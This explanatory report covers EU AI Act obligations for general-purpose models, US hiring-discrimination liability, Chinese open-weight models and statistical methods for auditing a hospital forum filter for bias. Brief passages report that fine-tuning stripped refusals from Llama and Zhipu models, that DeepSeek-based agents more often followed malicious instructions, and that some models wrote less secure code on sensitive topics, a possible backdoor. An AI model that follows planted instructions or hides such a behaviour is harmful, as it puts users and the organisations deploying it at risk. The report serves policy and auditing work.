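Providers of general-purpose models must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

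For some large language models with a dense transformer design, like RoBERTa's, the Commission accepts an estimate based on the number of weights $P$ and training tokens $D$. (Dense means that the whole network processes every token.)

$$C \approx 6PD$$

The 6 is there because each token requires about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out the adjustments. RoBERTa's base version has 125 million weights, according to Hugging Face's *roberta-base-1B-2*. It trained for 500,000 steps on batches of about 8,192 passages, each 512 tokens long, which makes about 2.1 trillion tokens:

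$$6 \times (1.25 \times 10^{8}) \times (2.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{21}$$

Most of those tokens are repeats, since RoBERTa was trained on the same 160 GB of text many times. The Commission counts repeats too. In one of its examples, 164 passes over 61 billion tokens count as about 10 trillion tokens. RoBERTa still reaches only about a sixtieth of the threshold, a gap far larger than the 30% error the Commission allows in such estimates. It also fills in missing words rather than generating text, so it meets neither part of the test.

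The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission allows exceptions for small models with unusually general abilities and large models with very narrow ones. RoBERTa seems unlikely to qualify for the first exception.

### Exemptions for open-source models

Newer open-weight generative models often exceed $10^{23}$ training operations. The Commission calculates $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ for one with only 1.7 billion weights. A developer that releases such a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If the developer is outside the EU, it doesn't need a representative there either. Every developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemptions don't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above $10^{25}$ operations.

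To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its limitations. It can't charge for the model, limit it to research, or require large users to buy a separate licence, but it can impose narrow safety restrictions.

The Commission argues that open models are already transparent, which is only partly true for a hospital. The hospital can examine the weights, but it loses its right to the documentation written for companies that build on the model, and the published information may not include error rates for different groups of patients.

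An organisation can also become responsible for a model it didn't develop. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and a company builds the model into a product sold there anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

A person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

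Suppose the forum team fully fine-tunes the model with 1.7 billion weights on its 8,000 comments. At 100 tokens each and ten passes, that is 8 million tokens:

$$6 \times (1.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 8 \times 10^{16}$$

A third of the original computing is about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations, or 1.5 million times what the team used. If the team didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would be a third of $10^{23}$, still far more than it used. The Commission expects few modifiers to meet the threshold at present. Those who do must document only their own changes, unless the original model has systemic risk.

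This test is easy to apply, but the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In the Llama 3 experiment described earlier, 100 harmless examples were enough to remove most of a model's refusals, and training on them takes far less than a third of the original computing. The Commission could still argue that such a change is significant, because the computing threshold is only indicative. In practice, though, someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result will usually have no duties as a model provider.

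### Why a small model can be part of a high-risk system

None of these thresholds applies to systems. A tool that ranks job applicants or helps decide who receives welfare benefits can be high-risk whether it uses RoBERTa, a large generative model or a simple formula learned from data, because the Act classifies tools by their purpose. Tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as converting applications to a standard format, are exempt from the high-risk category unless they profile people.

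The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its data for bias, document how it works and make human oversight possible. A deployer has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system. The provider of a tool built on RoBERTa will struggle to document exactly what the model was trained on, because RoBERTa's developers didn't release their copy of the text, though much of the source material is still public. The provider can't demand help from Meta either. The Act requires suppliers of components to help the provider of a high-risk system, but it exempts free open-source components that aren't general-purpose models.

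A deployer can become a provider without selling anything. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, this happens when it puts its own name on a system, substantially modifies one or repurposes one for a high-risk use. The hospital's forum filter isn't on the high-risk list, but the hospital could take on a provider's full duties if it adapted the filter to decide which patients need emergency care first.

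These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment and education. Rules for AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a date Leaseurope also gives. Data protection and discrimination law apply in the meantime.

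The amendment may also help organisations check for bias. To compare error rates by ethnicity or disability, a team needs to know who belongs to each group, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

### Employers and vendors in the United States

US discrimination law applies to an employer's decisions whether or not software helped to make them. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race and sex, among other characteristics, and separate laws cover age and disability. Under a theory called disparate impact, an employer can be liable even if no one meant to discriminate, if a practice screens out a protected group more often without a good enough business reason. The hospital couldn't defend itself just by showing that the bias came from Meta's training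 text.

The law is less settled on whether the software's seller is also liable. The main case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none of them. Many rejections arrived within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

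In July 2024 the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that the company recruited candidates, but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent". According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law had supported treating Workday as an agent, and the court wanted to avoid a loophole in liability (Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026)).

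The court has since conditionally allowed other applicants to join the age claims, and the group could include millions of people, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*. In June 2026 the court let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may use signs such as employment gaps, which can correlate with illness (Freeman Mathis & Gary). A classifier could learn the same pattern even without a disability field in its data. The court hasn't decided whether Workday's software discriminated.

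The agent theory requires an employer to have delegated part of its hiring. It fits the software company in the example well, but it doesn't obviously reach Meta or Hugging Face, to whom the hospital delegated nothing. If the hospital had fine-tuned RoBERTa itself, it would have no vendor to share liability with. Buying the product doesn't remove the hospital's own liability. SocialTalent's *Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself*, a recruitment company's commentary, notes that under the court's reading of California law both the tool's owner and its business customers can be liable. A contract can settle which of them ultimately pays, but the applicant can still sue either.

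Some states have added laws aimed at AI, and these are changing quickly. An amendment to Illinois civil rights law, effective 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 with duties for both developers and deployers, then postponed its start to 30 June 2026 to give legislators time to revise it. Employers in Colorado should check the current text rather than rely on summaries of the 2024 version.

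### Chinese open-weight models

The best generative models that an organisation can run itself are often Chinese. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published an investigation that treats this as a national security problem. They compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which US carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

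The chairmen looked at three companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what they found:

- Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day.
- DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families to "non-trivial" use, meaning at least $5,000 in computing costs for each. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one built into a larger system could take up to six months.
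- Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.

According to the investigation, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading model hub over the previous year. Longpre and colleagues had found a share of 17.1% for models released between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly ahead of the US share of 15.8%. The two figures cover different periods and may have been counted differently. More than half of the downloads in the earlier study went to models from unaffiliated users and international online groups, some of whom repackage other developers' work. If a hobbyist in Germany compresses and uploads a Qwen model, for example, it could count as Chinese, German or neither.

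A September 2025 evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those built on US models to follow malicious instructions. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China cited the evaluation in a letter to Airbnb. This weakness should worry a hospital whose agent reads incoming messages and can change records, but it matters much less for a classifier that only returns a label. The DeepSeek models tested are also over a year old now.

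NIST has since identified a Zhipu model as the open-weight model most capable of hacking. The chairmen report that removing most of its refusals cost an estimated $4,400. It then declined only 3% to 6% of requests, down from about 95%. This is evidence that releasing the model is dangerous, since criminals can download it too, but not that a hospital would be harmed by using it to summarise notes. The hospital wouldn't make anyone safer by choosing another model.

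The chairmen also cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. Someone could have planted this behaviour, but it could also be a side effect of training a model to avoid those topics. An ordinary test of coding ability would miss it either way.

In their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen concede that these models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

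Another advantage is that a hospital can run downloaded weights on its own server without sending the developer anything. This addresses one of the main worries. Chinese law can require companies to assist the security authorities, which is a good reason not to send patient records to a service in China. Airbnb's models run on US-based infrastructure, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Running a model locally doesn't remove a backdoor or undo choices made during training, such as which political claims the model repeats.

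It also does not guarantee that the next version will be available on the same terms. The chairmen note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. An organisation can keep running its existing copy if the licence allows, but it may have to switch when that copy becomes outdated.

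The chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The ban would depend on those records, because a buyer can't exclude Chinese models from a product like Cursor without knowing which model it uses. The records would be useful even without a ban, and just as useful for models descended from RoBERTa, an American model with its own faults.

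## What should be tested before and after deployment, and how well do the tests work?

Whoever made the weights, the hospital has to find out how its forum filter treats its own patients' comments. Once the team has checked the files' hashes and origin, it could run these tests in order:

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by group on local comments | Unequal errors in the hospital's own use | Gaps in groups too small to measure, and mistakes in the labels |
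| Pairs of comments that differ only in a group descriptor | A direct effect of naming the group | Effects of dialect, names and other indirect signs |
| Several fine-tuning seeds | Results that depend on luck in training | Faults that every run gets from the same labels and pretrained weights |
| Comments from a later period or another hospital | Reliance on local or temporary patterns | Changes that haven't happened yet |
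| A simpler model and the current human process | A model that adds nothing | Mistakes that all of them make |
| Monitoring after launch | Error rates that get worse over time | Small changes, and errors nobody labels |

### How many comments the team needs

Suppose the filter wrongly holds back 5% of one group's harmless comments and 8% of another's. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true rates are equal. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a formula for the number of harmless comments it needs from each group:

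$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The numerator is about 0.953 and the denominator is 0.0009, so $n$ is about 1,059. A simpler version of the formula gives about 1,055. Wider gaps can be detected with much smaller samples. For 5% against 10%, *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* calculates that 433 per group would be enough.

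Abusive comments don't count towards these totals. If one comment in 11 is abusive, as in the earlier example, and the team compares each group with everyone else, it has to label this many:

| Group's share of all comments | Harmless comments needed from the group | Comments to label in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,059 | 2,330 |
| 5% | 509 | 11,200 |
| 0.5% | 481 | 106,000 |

The test needs fewer harmless comments from a small group because the comparison group is large enough for the team to estimate that group's rate almost exactly. But the team has to label far more comments to find them. The bottom row could represent people who belong to two groups, one that writes 5% of comments and another that writes 10%, if the two characteristics are unrelated.

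The team has only 8,000 labelled comments and needs most of them for training. If it sets aside 2,000 for testing, a group that writes 5% of comments will contribute about 91 harmless ones. If everyone else's false positive rate is 5%, the team could reliably detect a higher rate for this group if it were about 13% or more, but not if it were 8%. The team would have only nine abusive comments from the group, far too few to compare true positive rates.

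Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, criticise audits that apply one cut-off to every group, because a gap of a given size is much weaker evidence of unfairness in a group of 10 than in one of 10,000. For small groups, they use a Bayesian test that gives a range of plausible values. If the filter flagged 7 of 90 harmless comments, the test, with its default flat prior, would give a 95% range of roughly 4% to 15% for the false positive rate, so the true rate could be the same as everyone else's 5% or three times as high.

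Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. If a system rejects 90% of all applicants, the probability that it rejects 35 out of 35 in one group by chance is

$$0.9^{35} \approx 0.025$$

which is just low enough to count as significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. With fewer than 35 people, the system could reject every one of them and the test still wouldn't find a disparity.

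*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports that a method detected the same planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs for a group of five people and about 95% for a group of 120. It recommends treating an undetected gap in a small group as unresolved and looking at how the system reaches its decisions instead. The forum team could read every comment from that group that the filter held back, since there would be few.

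### Changing only the group descriptor

Paired tests get around part of this problem because the team can write as many examples as it likes. It might take a harmless comment about side effects, add "as a Muslim woman", and see whether the score rises.

A changed answer is sometimes correct. If the descriptor is "pregnant" and the message asks about a new drug, an urgency classifier's rating should change. On the forum, a word that is an insult from a stranger may be an ordinary description when patients use it about themselves. The team should decide which changes it would accept, preferably with patients from the groups concerned, before it sees the results.

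The change may also have little to do with the group. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They then reanalysed an earlier study of medical triage, using paraphrases that altered the same share of the text as each original edit. Only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing. All five involved adding colourful language, and none involved gender.

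Comparisons should match the amount of text altered, because it can affect how many answers change. On one triage question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text altered by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%.

These results don't show that the models were fair. The triage study had only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the medical meaning, which would make a real gender effect harder to detect. The same method found bias in a larger test on biographies. Changing the person's gender to female lowered a Qwen model's log-odds of answering "professor" instead of "nurse" by about 0.5. The model was usually far more certain than that, so few answers changed. A similar shift could matter more for a comment near the forum's threshold, since it would raise a score from 0.45 to 0.57. The team should therefore compare scores as well as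 labels, which is easy with a RoBERTa classifier.

Artificial sentences can exaggerate the effect too. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that differences between groups inside models shrank by about half or more when researchers replaced template sentences with more natural paraphrases. Tests can also understate bias. Hofmann and colleagues' experiments showed that a test that names a race can miss prejudice about dialect.

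### Answers that change when nothing else does

Generative models usually choose each token partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running 16 invented patient cases through a clinical agent ten times each, with identical wording. The agent's decision differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs, ranging from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for caution about controlled drugs, which may partly explain the higher rate. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

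They call this rate the instability floor. An audit that finds a 9% change after adding "Black" to a record can't interpret that number without it. But a rate no higher than the floor isn't proof of fairness either. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities of a decision without and with the descriptor. The expected share of pairs that differ is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_0 + f_1) + (p_1 - p_0)^2$$

where $f = 2p(1-p)$ is the floor for each version. Suppose a descriptor doubles the probability that the agent refuses strong pain relief, from 10% to 20%. The two floors are 18% and 32%, which average 25%, and the squared difference adds just one point. The audit would find changes in 26% of pairs instead of 25%, although patients with that descriptor would be refused twice as often.

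The direction of the changes is much more informative. In 200 such pairs, the audit should find about 36 in which only the version with the descriptor leads to a refusal, and 16 in which only the other version does. If the descriptor had no effect, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the direction and reporting a separate floor for each type of decision, measured under both versions.

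They also found that taking the majority answer from five runs lowered the floor by 39%. Setting the temperature (which controls the randomness) to zero eliminated it for three of four models run on their own computer, but a model hosted by a commercial service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. If the hospital's live system uses random sampling, the team should test it with random sampling, because the version without randomness may treat patients differently.

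Sixteen cases are enough to show the problem exists, but too few to predict the floor for another system. A RoBERTa classifier doesn't sample its answers, so it should normally give the same comment the same score. The team can skip the repeated runs but still needs the paraphrase comparison.

### Other seeds, other data and simpler options

Classifiers with nearly equal accuracy can rely on different shortcuts, so the team should fine-tune with several seeds, perhaps five, and calculate each group's error rates for every run. The extra runs don't enlarge the test set, so five classifiers that all wrongly flag the same two comments add very little evidence about a small group. The team also needs to test the exact file it plans to install, rather than report an average of the five.

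Next, it can train on older comments and test on the latest few months, or borrow labelled comments from another hospital. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a widely used sepsis model, when checked on 38,455 hospital stays, missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. (Its maker has since revised it.) A model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth had an AUC of only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, and refitting it locally raised this to 0.75. Neither model is a text classifier, but BERT's advantage on the HIV messages similarly disappeared when it was tested on writing from new sources.

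The team should also train a much simpler model on the same comments, such as a logistic regression based on word counts. In the child protection study, a random forest predicted removals more accurately than RoBERTa. On a synthetic set of patients, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that logistic regression matched a more complex method (AUCs of 0.963 and 0.961), and that small changes to the input altered less than half as many decisions with logistic regression as with the other method. If the simple model does as well on the forum, the hospital should use it and avoid most of the questions about RoBERTa's origins.

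The last comparison is between the filter and the moderators. The moderators can label a fresh sample without seeing the filter's scores, while a separate panel that includes patients decides the correct labels. If the filter has a false positive rate of 8% for one group, that looks bad if the moderators' rate is 3%, but the filter might be an improvement if their rate is 12%.

### What KAISEN and RISED leave unproven

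Two frameworks published in 2026 combine many of these tests. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built a five-stage audit and tested it on synthetic patients, with 16 disease tasks and three simulated populations. They had put the unfairness into the data, so they knew what a good audit should find.

One stage is meant to determine whether unequal errors come from the model or from faulty labels. It was right in all 144 cases when the researchers gave it the correct data columns, but in none of the 48 cases when they gave it the wrong ones. In 36 of those 48, it reported no material disparity. The report contained no sign of an error. A real hospital wouldn't know in advance which columns were correct.

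The mitigation stage worked better. Setting a separate threshold for each insurance group reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, from an average of 0.51 to 0.22. Adjusting the scores to better match actual risks reduced the gap in only 19 runs. But separate thresholds require data on each person's group at the time of the decision, which the forum filter won't have, and they may raise legal problems.

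The paper shows how easily an audit can be too small. Its smallest subgroup, uninsured Black patients, had 30 people in the test data. The age gap was 0.11 and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, but the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 0.33 or more. The paper's power table also seems inconsistent. With 8,000 patients per group, it gives a 73% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 but lists the smallest detectable gap as 0.016. The first figure may be based only on patients who have the disease, and the second on all patients.

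RISED returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, depending on whether the whole confidence interval is on one side of a limit. Its developers tried it on seven health datasets, one of them synthetic, and three on credit or income. The verdicts are less informative than they look:

- **Stability.** A model of hospital readmission passed easily, because small changes to the input altered only 0.04% of its decisions. It probably scored hardly anyone above the threshold, so there were few decisions to change.
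- **Threshold.** This test counts how many decisions change when the threshold moves from 0.5 to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, with a limit of 10%. Nine of the ten models failed and the other was inconclusive. A shift that large should change many decisions, so the test says little about which model to choose.
- **Groups.** The readmission model's AUC differed by 0.26 between its best and worst groups, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.35. This is a useful finding that the overall AUC would have hidden.

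The limits come from published conventions rather than evidence about harm. Nobody has yet shown that models that pass either framework harm fewer patients than models that fail. Both sets of tests used tables of patient or personal data, not text, and neither included a model like RoBERTa. The forum team could borrow the three-way verdict but would have to choose its own limits.

### Monitoring after launch

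KAISEN's last stage watches for growing gaps after launch. It measures the gap $S_t$ between groups in each batch of 1,200 patients and keeps a running total:

$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + S_t - \mu_0 - 0.005)$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the normal gap, and an alarm sounds when $C_t$ reaches a chosen limit. If the gap rises from 0.20 to 0.30, each batch adds 0.095 to $C_t$. With a limit of 0.31, about the average in the main test, the alarm would sound after the fourth batch. On a forum with 30 comments a day, that would take 160 days.

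In the main test, Roy and colleagues introduced a sudden, large fault. The monitor detected it in 40 of 48 runs, after an average delay of about 3,000 patients. It had already raised 27 false alarms. All of these came from one simulated population, and seven of the eight missed faults came from another. A hospital therefore can't safely reuse an alarm limit that worked elsewhere.

Monitoring also needs correct labels. If moderators see only the comments the filter holds back, they'll notice false positives but never learn how much abuse got through. They also need to review a random sample of the comments it passes.

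### When human review helps

Human review can reduce the harm from false positives but still leave it unequal between groups. In the earlier example, the filter held back 4% of group A's harmless comments and 8% of group B's. If moderators release nine in ten of these comments from each group, the final rates are 0.4% and 0.8%. If they mostly trust the filter and release only half, the rates are 2% and 4%. In both cases, group B's harmless comments are still twice as likely to wait in the queue and to be removed. Reviewing held comments also doesn't catch the 20% of abuse that the filter passes.

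It is unclear how much moderators would defer to the score. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites an experiment in which expert analysts followed an AI agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices about how to analyse data. That figure may not apply to comment moderation, which is a different job. The paper also cites interviews with child protection workers, whose use of a risk score depended partly on pressure from their organisation and on what they knew about the case. Review is more likely to help when staff have time, information the model lacks, and permission to disagree.

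The hospital can test whether moderators defer to the filter by mixing held comments with a random sample of passed ones and hiding the scores, so moderators can't tell what the filter decided. If they release many more harmless comments from this mixed queue than from the normal one, they have been deferring to it. The mixed queue also supplies the labels for monitoring.

### When to stop, and when to do without a model

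A classifier can do well on all these tests and still predict the wrong thing. Suppose the hospital trains one to predict which patients' messages will lead to an emergency admission. Without help, 40% of patients who mention chest pain would be admitted. But nurses call 90% of them straight away, and only 5% of those end up in hospital. The recorded rate is

$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 8.5\%$$

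If patients with stomach pain get no call and 10% of them are admitted, the classifier will learn to put them ahead of patients with chest pain. Its predictions would match the records, so a test on past data wouldn't reveal the problem.

Zhang and Coston describe a remedy, training only on patients who got no call. This works if the data include everything relevant that nurses used to decide whom to call, and if some patients similar to those called were not called. A chatbot asked to write the training code is unlikely to notice the problem on its own. In healthcare examples, none of the first six models tested handled it without a hint, and five newer ones did so in 2% of responses. With explicit instructions, the rate was 99% to 100% across all the settings tested.

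The hospital should not deploy a model built to predict the wrong outcome, however accurately it does so. It also should not deploy if the whole confidence interval for a gap between groups is above the limit it set beforehand, if the model performs much worse on newer comments, or if nobody will have time to review decisions and label samples after launch.

An inconclusive result is harder to act on. For a forum filter with quick human review, the hospital might reasonably start with a small trial and collect more data. For software that sets the order in which a nurse reads emergency messages, the hospital should keep its existing process until it knows that the software doesn't miss more emergencies in one group than in another.

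Even a valid model may be the wrong choice. Zhang and Coston point out that validity doesn't settle whether child protection agencies should use predictive software, given concerns about surveillance and institutional power. A family can object to being scored at all, however low the error rate is.

For the forum, a simpler argument against using a model may be that a moderator could read every comment. At 30 comments a day and 20 seconds each, this would take ten minutes a day. Labelling the 11,200 comments needed to check one small group would take about 62 hours, slightly more than moderating the whole forum by hand for a year. At 3,000 comments a day, reading everything would take almost 17 hours of staff time daily, and 62 hours of testing would be much easier to justify.
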